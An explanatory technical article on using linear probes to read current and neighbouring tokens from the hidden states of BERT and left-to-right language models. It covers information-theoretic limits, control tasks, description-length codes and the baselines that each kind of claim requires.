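# What linear probes at intermediate layers of language models reveal about the tokens they encode

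## Masked language models, hidden states and linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a neural network to find out what information those vectors hold. A language model keeps one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Each vector initially represents its own token, and the model then updates it layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens. Halfway through the network, the vector at the position of "dog" may hold information about the neighbouring words as well as "dog". Researchers can test for each of these with a separate probe, one trained to recover the token at that position, another the token just before it, and so on.

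Many of the published results concern BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder, a model in which each position can use information from tokens before and after it. Most chatbots use left-to-right models, in which each position uses information only from itself and earlier tokens. The two kinds of model otherwise have nearly the same architecture.

### From a sentence to hidden states

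*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) turned it into an encoder. One of the examples in *BERT*, "my dog is hairy", is short enough to follow all the way through.

BERT first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. In "my dog is hairy", each word is one token. BERT adds a special marker before the sentence and another after it, which makes six positions. For each position, the model looks up a learned vector for the token, called its embedding, and adds a second learned vector for the position. It adds a third to tell two passages apart when the input has two. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, each of these vectors has 768 numbers. The next step, attention, doesn't account for order by itself, so without the position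 vector "dog" would get the same result in "my dog is hairy" as in "hairy is my dog".

The six vectors then go through twelve layers of the same build, and each layer has two steps. Attention comes first and moves information between positions. From the vector at position $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, and from the vector at every position $j$ a key $u_j$ and a value $v_j$. All of these are linear transformations with learned weights. Position $i$ then receives a weighted average of the values:

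$$\mathrm{out}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot u_j}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the length of the queries and keys, and the softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If the query at "hairy" matches the key at "dog" much better than it matches the other keys, the output at "hairy" comes mostly from "dog". BERT-base runs twelve of these computations in parallel in every layer, each on vectors of 64 numbers, and merges their outputs.

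The second step, a feed-forward network, processes each position separately, using the same weights at every position. It expands the vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the result back to 768. Because this step moves no information between positions, a probe that predicts "dog" from the vector at "hairy" is either using information that attention moved there or has learned which words tend to appear near "hairy". Distinguishing between these explanations requires baselines.

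Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there, and BERT then rescales the sum:

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(h + \mathrm{step}(h)\big)$$

Hidden states change little from one layer to the next. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared vectors from BERT-base with those one layer earlier to find the nearest match. The match was usually at the same position, even though this lookup involved no training.

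The hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ is the model's vector for position $i$ after layer $l$, with $l = 0$ for the embeddings. With 6 positions and 13 values of $l$, "My dog is hairy" has 78 hidden states, and a researcher can probe any of them.

### Learning by restoring hidden tokens

An encoder cannot learn by predicting every token from the full text, because the answer would be sitting in the input. Masked language modelling gets round this by damaging the input first. Devlin and colleagues select 15% of the tokens in each training text at random. Suppose that "hairy" is one of them:

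- in 80% of cases a placeholder, the mask token, takes its place;
- in 10% a random token does, so that the input might read "my dog is apple";
- in the other 10% "hairy" stays where it is.

The target is "hairy" every time. From the final hidden state at that position the model computes a score for each of the 30,000 vocabulary entries, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative log probability of the original token, averaged over the set $M$ of selected positions:

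$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged text. The other 85% of positions add nothing to this loss. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, then, about 120 turn into mask tokens, 15 into random ones, and 15 stay as they are but still count.

A small share of the target tokens is replaced with random tokens, and another small share is left unchanged, because mask tokens never occur in the texts on which people later use the model. As a side effect, the model needs a usable hidden state at every position, since nothing in the input marks a random or unchanged token as a target.

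Left-to-right models hide the answer by blocking attention to later positions. Before the softmax in the attention step, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of zero. The hidden state at "dog" can then depend on "my" and "dog" but not on "hairy", so the model can learn to predict the next token at every position instead of at 15% of them.

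Developers can switch between the two regimes on the same weights. The experiments in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) include such a switch for Gemma-3, a small left-to-right model. The switch involves removing the restriction on attention, adding a mask token to the vocabulary, and training with 30% of the tokens masked. All the weights carry over when the restriction is restored. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-Encoders for Fast Long-Context Inference on CPU* describes much the same method for two encoders that began as left-to-right models.

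### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for networks that classify images, and it carries over to text unchanged. Take a trained network and freeze it, so that nothing done afterwards alters its weights. Collect the vectors $h$ from one layer, along with the label that each vector ought to reveal, and fit

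$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

by minimising cross-entropy, which is the same negative log probability as in BERT's training. The matrix $W$ has one row per label. The probe multiplies $h$ by each row, adds that label's constant from $b$, and picks the label with the highest score. The accuracy that counts is the one on held-out text. Brunner and colleagues split their data by sentence for this reason, so that no test sentence had contributed a single token to the training set.

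Restricting the probe to a linear map has two advantages. The networks that Alain and Bengio studied end in a linear map followed by a softmax, so a linear probe tests whether an earlier layer already holds the information in a form that this last step could use. Fitting a linear probe is also a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The comparison doesn't quite fit token probes. A probe with 30,000 labels on vectors of 768 numbers has about 23 million weights in $W$, so unlike a thermometer, it can learn a good deal about language by itself.

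When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block. The network computes each layer from the one before, so no layer can hold more information about the photograph than its predecessor. The error falls because a simple classifier can use the information more easily in later layers. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside a printout of raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but a person could recognize the danger quickly only from the picture.

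A failed linear probe therefore shows only that no linear readout worked, and the hidden state may still encode the token nonlinearly. In transformers, the argument about information holds for a whole layer but not for a single position, because attention can bring in information from other positions. A single hidden state can therefore actually gain information about a neighbouring token in later layers.

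### A grid of layers and offsets

To probe for tokens, a researcher uses as the label the identity of the token at some fixed distance from the probed position. This distance is the offset $k$: 0 for the position itself, −1 for the token before it, 1 for the token after it. Every combination of layer and offset gets its own probe,

$$p_k^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_k^{(l)}\,h_i^{(l)} + b_k^{(l)}\big),$$

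which predicts the token $x_{i+k}$ from the hidden state at $i$. Write $A(l,k)$ for the share of held-out positions at which the top-scoring token is the right one. The results then form a grid. With BERT-base and the probe at "is" in "my dog is hairy", the columns correspond to these targets:

| Layer | k = −2 ("my") | k = −1 ("dog") | k = 0 ("is") | k = 1 ("hairy") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | A(0, −2) | A(0, −1) | A(0, 0) | A(0, 1) |
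| 1 | A(1, −2) | A(1, −1) | A(1, 0) | A(1, 1) |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 12 | A(12, −2) | A(12, −1) | A(12, 0) | A(12, 1) |

Each column shows at which depth a given neighbour becomes readable and whether it fades again. Each row shows how wide a stretch of text a single vector covers at that depth. The top row is a useful reference because no attention has run yet, so whatever a probe achieves there at an offset other than 0 comes from the statistics of language.

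The same cell can mean different things in different models. At $k = 1$, the target is the next token, which an encoder has in its input and can copy through attention, while a left-to-right model has to predict it. At $k = 0$, the target is the token at the current position, which an encoder can recover from its input unless that position is masked, in which case it has to predict the token.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained such a grid of probes for Llama-2-7b, a left-to-right model with 32 layers. The grid covered the embeddings, every layer and the final output, at offsets from −3 to 1, for a total of 34 × 5 = 170 probes. They trained each probe on a sample of 428,000 tokens, which took six to eight hours on a graphics processor, so the full grid took more than a thousand hours of computing.

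Brunner and colleagues ran the encoder counterpart on BERT-base, covering offsets from −3 to 3. Unlike the formula above, their linear probe estimates the target's input vector, and a nearest-neighbour search then picks the closest token from the same input, which had 58 tokens on average. Choosing among 58 candidates is far easier than choosing among the 32,000 in Llama-2-7b's vocabulary, so percentages from the two designs are not directly comparable.

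### Encoders in current use

People still use BERT, which is now eight years old. *NeoBERT* (Le Breton, Fournier et al., 2025) puts the combined downloads of BERT and RoBERTa, a 2019 model that trains the same design on more data, at over 110 million. Encoders like these remain in use alongside much larger left-to-right models because they need little compute to process text. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) mentions their use in search systems that feed documents to chatbots, in filtering training data, and as reward models for reinforcement learning.

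The most influential successor is ModernBERT, which Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) trained on two trillion tokens and described in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish encoder, says that ModernBERT's design has become the de facto standard for language-specific encoders. *NeoMME* (2026) also lists EuroBERT, the multilingual mmBERT, and Ettin, a suite that pairs encoders with left-to-right models of the same shape and training data. This pairing would make Ettin very well suited to probing comparisons. UltraBERT, from October 2026, is the first encoder to reach the state of the art in both classification and retrieval. Its training mixes texts that have 5% of their tokens masked with texts that have 50% masked.

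| Encoder | Year | Layers | Numbers per vector | Position information | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base / large) | 2018 | 12 / 24 | 768 / 1,024 | added to the embedding | restore 15% of tokens, 80/10/10 rule |
| ModernBERT (base / large) | 2024 | 22 / 28 | 768 / 1,024 | inside attention | restore 30% of tokens |
| NeoBERT | 2025 | 28 | 768 | inside attention | restore 20% of tokens, always masked |
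| EdgeCoder-31M | 2026 | 8 | 384 | inside attention | spot replaced tokens, reconstruct tokens from neighbours |

Some of these differences could well change a probe's results. BERT adds position to the hidden state. Newer encoders mostly apply it only when computing attention, which leaves no lasting trace of position in the vectors, as Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) point out in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*. In training, NeoBERT never has to recover a token that was replaced with a random one or left unchanged. ModernBERT limits attention to a 128-token window in two out of three layers, though that should hardly matter for offsets of a few tokens.

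The training task probably matters most. Some encoders, such as DeBERTaV3, learn by judging for each token whether a smaller model has swapped it for another. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this task requires only one bit per token from the last layer, so the model can discard the token's identity. The paper cites indirect evidence for this. After identical further training, DeBERTaV3-base scored 20.2 on a standard retrieval benchmark, against 38.9 for BERT-base.

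The EdgeCoder models add a second training task, in which the final hidden states of two tokens must together contain enough information to reconstruct a token between them, up to ten positions away from either. A good probe result at $k = -1$ would therefore partly reflect this training. BERT had no such task, so any neighbouring tokens that a probe recovers from its hidden states are a by-product of training it to restore masked words and to judge whether one passage follows another.

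## What a probe's accuracy measures and what it has to beat

Suppose that a linear probe on layer 8 of BERT-base correctly identifies the previous token at 40% of held-out positions. The hidden state may hold the previous token in an easily readable form, but some of the correct answers may also be guesses, just as a person who sees "Francisco" can guess "San". The 40% is evidence about the hidden state only if we know how accurate the same probe would be when the hidden state held no trace of the previous token.

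### Information that is present

Information theory measures how much one quantity tells us about another by their mutual information. Let $Y$ be the token that the probe has to name and $h$ the hidden state:

$$I(Y;h) = \mathrm{H}(Y) - \mathrm{H}(Y \mid h)$$

The entropy $\mathrm{H}(Y)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify the token to someone who doesn't know $h$. $\mathrm{H}(Y \mid h)$ is the average number still needed by someone who knows $h$ and can run any computation on it, however long. If these are 9 bits and 2 bits, the mutual information is the difference, 7 bits.

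*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that probing should estimate the mutual information between $Y$ and $h$. A probe's expected cross-entropy can never fall below $\mathrm{H}(Y \mid h)$, so subtracting that cross-entropy from $\mathrm{H}(Y)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no reason to prefer a linear probe to a deep network.

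Pimentel and colleagues then show that this view makes probing nearly pointless. By the data-processing inequality, which also applied to photographs in ResNet-50, BERT's hidden states cannot hold more information about, say, a word's part of speech than the sentence does. They also hold no less if no two sentences produce the same vectors, which the researchers assume because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. A perfect probe would then measure only how predictable parts of speech are from English sentences, not anything about BERT.

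The argument is even more damaging for token probes. If every hidden state is unique to its sentence and position, someone with unlimited computation could identify the sentence from any one vector and read off all its tokens. Every cell below the top row in the grid of layers and offsets would then show 100% accuracy.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in left-to-right models, two different texts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. For any two texts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two texts. For example, if the texts first differ at position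 12, one attention head that attends almost only to position 12 is enough. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted any two vectors less than 0.000001 apart as a collision. They found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They then took the ten texts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

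They also recovered the texts with an algorithm called SipIt, which takes the hidden states of one layer at all positions and works from left to right. At each position it runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, then keeps that token. It recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in an average of 28 seconds each. Recovering a text from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

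So the hidden state at position 50 contains the token at position 12 in practically every left-to-right model, including one with random weights, and showing this for a particular model reveals nothing specific to it. The theorem doesn't cover encoders, for which uniqueness is still an assumption, though a plausible one. It also doesn't cover the next token in a left-to-right model, which isn't yet part of the model's input.

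### Information that a probe can extract

In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues accept the mathematics of the mutual information argument but think probes should measure how accessible the information is. If every possible sentence had its own serial number, that number would have exactly as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors have, yet BERT's vectors are far more useful because their information is easier to extract.

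Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already turned accessibility into a quantity. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. By the standard measure it contains the opponent's plans in full, since unlimited computation would break the cipher. They therefore let the measure depend on the reader. Choose a family $V$ of predictors that the reader may use, and define

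$$\mathrm{H}_V(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](Y)\big], \qquad I_V(h \to Y) = \mathrm{H}_V(Y) - \mathrm{H}_V(Y \mid h)$$

Here $f[h](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the correct token given $h$, and the infimum picks out the best predictor in the family. $\mathrm{H}_V(Y)$ is the same infimum for predictors that don't receive $h$. The difference $I_V$ is the usable information, or V-information.

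Usable information equals mutual information when $V$ contains every function, and measures linear decodability in bits when $V$ contains only linear probes. A linear probe that ignores $h$ can use only the constants in $b$, so at best it predicts each token at its overall frequency. For linear probes, $I_V$ is therefore the number of bits per token that the best probe saves compared with predicting from these frequencies.

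Mutual information can be at its maximum when usable information is zero. Let $h$ consist of two independent numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be "yes" when the signs differ. The two numbers determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy has all its weights at zero and always gives "yes" a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

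Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation, so it makes sense to compare layers. Decrypting a message increases usable information, and so does a BERT layer that copies a neighbouring token into directions that a linear map can pick out.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation of probing and call for a proper definition of ease of extraction. Their own measurements illustrate the need for one. They trained deep probes for part of speech on BERT and on fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector regardless of context. In theory BERT can never score lower than fastText, but in Basque it scored 0.06 bits lower because a real probe with limited training data doesn't find all the information in the vectors. Even with large probes, they measured what a particular kind of probe could extract.

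Accuracy is a coarser measure than cross-entropy. If a hidden state raises the probe's probability for the correct token from 1% to 30% while another token stays at 35%, the accuracy at that position is still zero. This happens often with tens of thousands of labels, so a token probe's cross-entropy is worth reporting alongside its accuracy.

### Guessing from word pairs

Take 1,000 held-out positions at which one of four words stands, and suppose that a probe has to name the token before it. The counts here are invented:

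| Current token | Positions | Most frequent previous token | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francisco | 50 | San | 49 |
| than | 150 | more | 60 |
| the | 600 | of | 150 |
| dog | 200 | the | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 329 |

Always guessing "of" is right 150 times, or 15.0% of the time. Looking up the current token in this table gives the right answer 32.9% of the time, without using the rest of the sentence. If a probe on layer 8 reaches 40%, it beats the constant guess by 25 percentage points but the lookup table by only 7.1.

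A linear probe can learn such a table from the embeddings alone, for example by setting the row of $W$ for "San" to give a high score when multiplied by the embedding of "Francisco". But the top row of the grid is a limited baseline because, with 768 numbers per vector, $W$ has a rank of at most 768, so the probe can store only a compressed version of a table with 30,522 rows and columns. Counting pairs directly in the training text avoids this limit, but the counts for "dog" don't help with "puppy". It is safest to run both baselines and subtract the higher score.

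Testing a probe at layer 0 can also reveal mistakes in an experiment. In *Won't You Be My Neighbor?*, a student project at Stanford, Chinchinian, Gupta and Vorperian probed BERT for tokens up to ten positions away. Their probes predicted the previous token almost perfectly, and better than the current one. The students suggested that attention might be responsible. But the accuracy was just as striking at layer 0, where attention has not yet run, so the vector cannot contain the previous token. Guessing from common word pairs could not produce such high accuracy either. The most likely cause is a shift of one position between vectors and labels, although the students checked their code for bugs and found none. Such a shift would also explain why their probes did better on earlier tokens than on later ones.

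A probe can also guess a token from context beyond word pairs. In "the United States of America", the hidden state at "of" might encode "United" and "of" but not "States", and a probe for the previous token could still predict "States". One way to detect this is to replace "States" with the mask token, run BERT again, and apply the same probe. Any remaining accuracy comes from the rest of the sentence. A stricter test substitutes an unlikely word, as in "the United spoons of America". Predicting "spoons" shows that the probe read the previous token from the hidden state, whereas predicting "States" shows that it guessed from the other words.

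### How much a probe can learn by itself

A token probe for Llama-2-7b, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, has about 131 million weights in $W$, compared with 23.4 million for BERT-base. The Llama-2-7b probes that Feucht and colleagues trained had about 300 weights per training example.

Testing on held-out text stops a probe from getting credit for memorising individual examples, but not for learning regularities that also hold in new text, such as "San" coming before "Francisco". In a token probe, the worries about regularities in language and about the probe's capacity are the same worry, because the weight matrix has room to store those regularities.

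Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the best-known test for this. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 labels, and proceeded as follows:

1. For every word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 labels at random. "Dog" might get label 17.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict these arbitrary labels.
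4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the selectivity.

The arbitrary labels have no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The hidden states came from ELMo, an encoder from before BERT that uses recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. It has two layers above its embeddings. These are the results for the first:

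| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate at part-of-speech tagging, but the large nonlinear one is almost as accurate at predicting randomly assigned labels. Its 97.3% tagging accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's representations separate words by part of speech.

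Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6%) than the one on the first layer, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to decode from that layer.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy, but Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the premise that success on a control task can only come from the probe. Its method, which reads out properties by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random labels. This second objection is sound because, in Hewitt and Liang's own results, the same linear probe scores 71.2% on the control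 task at ELMo's first layer and 65.2% at its second. Control accuracy therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can read the word's identity from the representation.

### Adapting the control to tokens

The original method for building a control task fails when the target is a token. At $k = 0$, the correct label is already a fixed function of the word. If the control task assigns each vocabulary entry another entry as its label, with no label used twice, its best probe is the original probe with the rows of $W$ reordered. The two probes have the same accuracy, so the selectivity is zero whatever the hidden states contain.

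At $k = -1$, one could assign a random "previous token" to every current token. A probe that reads the current token well could then approach 100% accuracy on these assignments, far above what real word pairs allow, so selectivity could be negative even for a probe that reads the real previous token quite well.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests a better control design. It uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main results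 beat this control.

For a neighbouring token, the equivalent control shuffles labels among positions that share the same current token. If "dog" occurs 200 times, for example, the control randomly redistributes the previous tokens among those occurrences, separately in the training and test text. "The" is still the best guess before "dog", and is correct equally often, but the label is now unrelated to the sentence that produced the vector. If a probe scores 40% on the real labels and 33% on the shuffled ones, the 7-point difference comes from information about the actual sentence. The control uses the same layer and the same number of weights, so it also reflects how well that layer preserves the current token.

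### Smaller probes and shorter codes

Another approach is to reduce how much the probe can store. A matrix of rank $r$ is the product of two thin matrices, which for BERT-base have $r \times (768 + 30{,}522)$ weights in total. At rank 10 that is 313,000 weights, compared with 23.4 million for the full matrix. Chinchinian and colleagues instead trained a 768 × 768 matrix and passed its output through BERT's own frozen matrix for scoring tokens, which leaves about 590,000 weights to train.

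Rank 10 was enough for 45 parts of speech, but there is no reason to expect it to separate 30,522 tokens well. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which presents a software package for probing, mentions rank as a measure of complexity when there are many labels, and varies complexity over a range. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues explain that testing at a single low complexity is not enough. If only the simplest probes count, the best representation of a word for many tasks is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the word, which contains no context. They recommend plotting accuracy against complexity and comparing whole curves.

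Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, fold accuracy and effort into one number. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states make the labels easy to predict, a short message is enough. In the version of the method that is easier to implement, called the online code, the data go out in blocks:

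1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. Each label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions are cheap.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are through.

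A probe that needs a lot of data to become accurate makes poor early predictions, which increase the total code length. Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, whose length includes the bits needed to specify the probe's weights to the required precision. Both codes gave similar results.

They applied this to the part-of-speech control task on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). The online code lengths gave the correct order, with 173,000 bits for the real labels and 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the embeddings was higher for the random labels in eight, while the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

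With 30,522 possible labels, a token probe's first block takes 14.9 bits per label. A token that hasn't yet appeared in the training blocks still takes many bits, even if the hidden states encode it cleanly, because its row of $W$ has been fit without any examples of it. The total bit counts are therefore useful for comparing layers, or real labels with shuffled ones, on the same text, but they don't mean much alone.

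### Conditioning on layer 0

Subtracting the layer-0 score from a later layer's score to remove word-pair guesses can understate what the later layer adds if that layer has lost some information about the current token. In the invented example, the current token alone gives 32.9%. Suppose the hidden state at layer 11 is vague about the current token but holds useful information about the previous one, and its probe reaches 30%. The difference is −2.9 points, so layer 11 would wrongly appear to add nothing.

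Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the probe both vectors. With $h^{(0)}$ for the embedding and $h^{(l)}$ for the later hidden state at the same position, they compare two probes of the same size:

$$\mathrm{Perf}\big([h^{(0)};\,h^{(l)}]\big) - \mathrm{Perf}\big([h^{(0)};\,\mathbf{0}]\big)$$

The semicolon joins the two vectors end to end, and $\mathbf{0}$ is a block of zeros that fills the empty half. The later layer no longer has to encode what the embedding already provides. If the first probe reaches 45% in the example, layer 11 adds 12.1 points. If we measure performance by negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates conditional usable information in bits.

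The correction changed a published result about RoBERTa. Measured by simple subtraction, information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. With conditioning, only the information that the embedding also supplies fades, and the rest persists much deeper into the network. In ELMo, conditioning reduced the gap between the two layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02. It did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

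For token probes, the baseline can include more than the current token. Adding the embeddings of the tokens at $i-2$ and $i+1$ would also account for some tokens that can be guessed from the surrounding words, such as "States" between "United" and "of".

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) deal with correlated features by reversing the direction of a probe. They predict the hidden state from a set of features, then leave one feature out and measure how much worse the prediction gets. To apply this to tokens, one would predict $h_i$ from the embeddings of the current and neighbouring tokens, then drop the previous token's embedding. This also measures how much of the vector the previous token accounts for, which a probe's accuracy can't show because a probe may perfectly read even a small component of the vector.

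### Untrained models

Even when a probe beats a word-pair baseline, the gain may not come from training. The closest precedent for neighbour probes is *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018). Zhang and Bowman trained recurrent networks on several tasks, including language modelling and translation, and left one network with its random initial weights. Small nonlinear probes then predicted nearby words from a single hidden state, choosing among about 1,000 words of moderate frequency. Probes on the untrained network were more accurate than those on any trained network, because its random weights mixed information about neighbouring words into each hidden state and no training had removed it.

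Untrained networks also did well at part-of-speech tagging when the probe had plenty of training data. With all the data, a probe on the untrained network's first layer reached 93.7%, against 96.7% for the best language model. With 1% of the data, the untrained network fell to 74.5% and the trained one to 94.8%, while giving each word its most frequent tag scored 81.8%. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the probe on the untrained network had been memorising combinations of neighbouring words, which takes many examples. Voita and Titov found similar differences with code lengths. For grammatical relations at ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 94.0% for the trained model and 90.3% for a version with random weights above the embeddings, but the online code took 74,000 bits for the trained model and 106,000 for the random one.

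These results may not fully carry over to transformers. With small random weights, attention spreads almost evenly over all positions, so the previous token contributes about as much to the vector as one twenty places away. An untrained transformer is therefore probably a weaker baseline than an untrained recurrent network, but confirming this for a given model requires measuring it.

### What a failed linear probe leaves open

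Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their theorem that when a probe fails on earlier tokens in a left-to-right model, it never means that the information is gone. The relevant difference between two vectors may be tiny, or it may lie in a nonlinear pattern like the one with the two signs.

It is hard to tell how often nonlinear encoding is the reason. Hewitt and Liang also probed ELMo for the word that each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, reached 89.0%, and a network with one hidden layer reached 92.3%. The gap could mean that some of the information is encoded nonlinearly. But the network also scored 93.0% on the control task, so part of its lead may come from learning the task itself rather than from reading information already in ELMo's representations.

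A probe can also have low accuracy because it was trained on too little data. A token that never occurs in the probe's training text will almost never be its top prediction. Low accuracy averaged over the whole vocabulary may just reflect thousands of rare tokens, so it helps to report accuracy by frequency band.

A linear probe's failure to recover a token doesn't show that the model has no access to it. Later layers can also use nonlinear operations, because attention multiplies queries by keys and the feed-forward step is nonlinear. Testing whether a model uses the information a probe can read requires interventions.

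A failure is more informative if the same probe succeeds at $k = 0$ on the same layer and text, because this rules out a broken set-up. A nonlinear probe can then test for information the linear one missed, but it has to beat its own shuffled control.

### Minimum controls for a neighbouring token

For a token probe at an offset other than 0, these are the controls that different claims require:

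- **The hidden state adds something to the current token.** The probe on $[h^{(0)}; h^{(l)}]$ has to beat the one on $[h^{(0)}; \mathbf{0}]$, and both scores belong next to a count-based word-pair baseline on the same text.
- **The extra accuracy isn't due to the size of the probe.** The real labels have to beat labels shuffled among occurrences of the same current token, at several ranks or with several amounts of training data.
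- **The probe reads the neighbour and doesn't infer it from context.** Its answer has to change when an unlikely word replaces the neighbour in the input.
- **Training made the neighbour readable.** The trained model has to beat the same architecture with random weights.
- **One layer encodes the neighbour better than another.** The difference has to exceed the variation between repeated runs. Niu, Lu and Penn, in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, point to a published probe for tense whose accuracy differed by only 0.3% between a middle layer and a late layer of BERT. They ran their own experiments with 20 random seeds each.

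## Recovering the token at the probed position

Recovering the token at the probed position (offset 0) is easy from the embeddings, but could get harder as later layers mix in information from other tokens. Published accuracies for the last layer of BERT-base range from 51% to 93%, mostly because researchers used different probing tasks.

### A lookup among the tokens of one input

The 93% comes from Brunner and colleagues, whose linear probe estimates an input vector and then finds the nearest actual input vector in the same text. They used 408 sentence pairs (21,723 tokens) from a paraphrase corpus. At offset 0, a hit means the estimate from $h_i$ is closest to $x_i$, the input vector at the same position. Random guessing would succeed 1.7% of the time.

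Comparing $h_i$ with the input vectors without a trained map works well up to about layer 4. Accuracy then falls steadily. With the trained map, the lookup still recovers 93% of tokens at layer 12, so most of the information that identifies a token is still present, but in a different form. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units did about as well as the linear one. The curves looked similar on two other datasets, whose examples average 11 and 39 tokens.

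The target $x_i$ also includes the vectors for position and passage, which complicates the result. In one example, both sentences say that a "pie business" doesn't fit a company's growth strategy, so "pie" occurs twice with two different input vectors. Identifying the right vector takes more than the word itself, and a hidden state that encoded only its own position would always be enough. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains much, because earlier work found that BERT discards much of the positional information after layer 3. Still, a map trained to predict the token embedding alone would have been a cleaner test.

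The lookup worked better with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, than with Euclidean distance, which also depends on their lengths. Brunner and colleagues conjecture that BERT encodes a token's identity mainly in the direction of the vector. The fitting method could also contribute to the difference. When the probed vector leaves the token uncertain, a map trained to minimise squared error moves its estimate toward the average of all input vectors. A Euclidean lookup is then more likely to return tokens near that average, while a cosine lookup is less sensitive to this shift.

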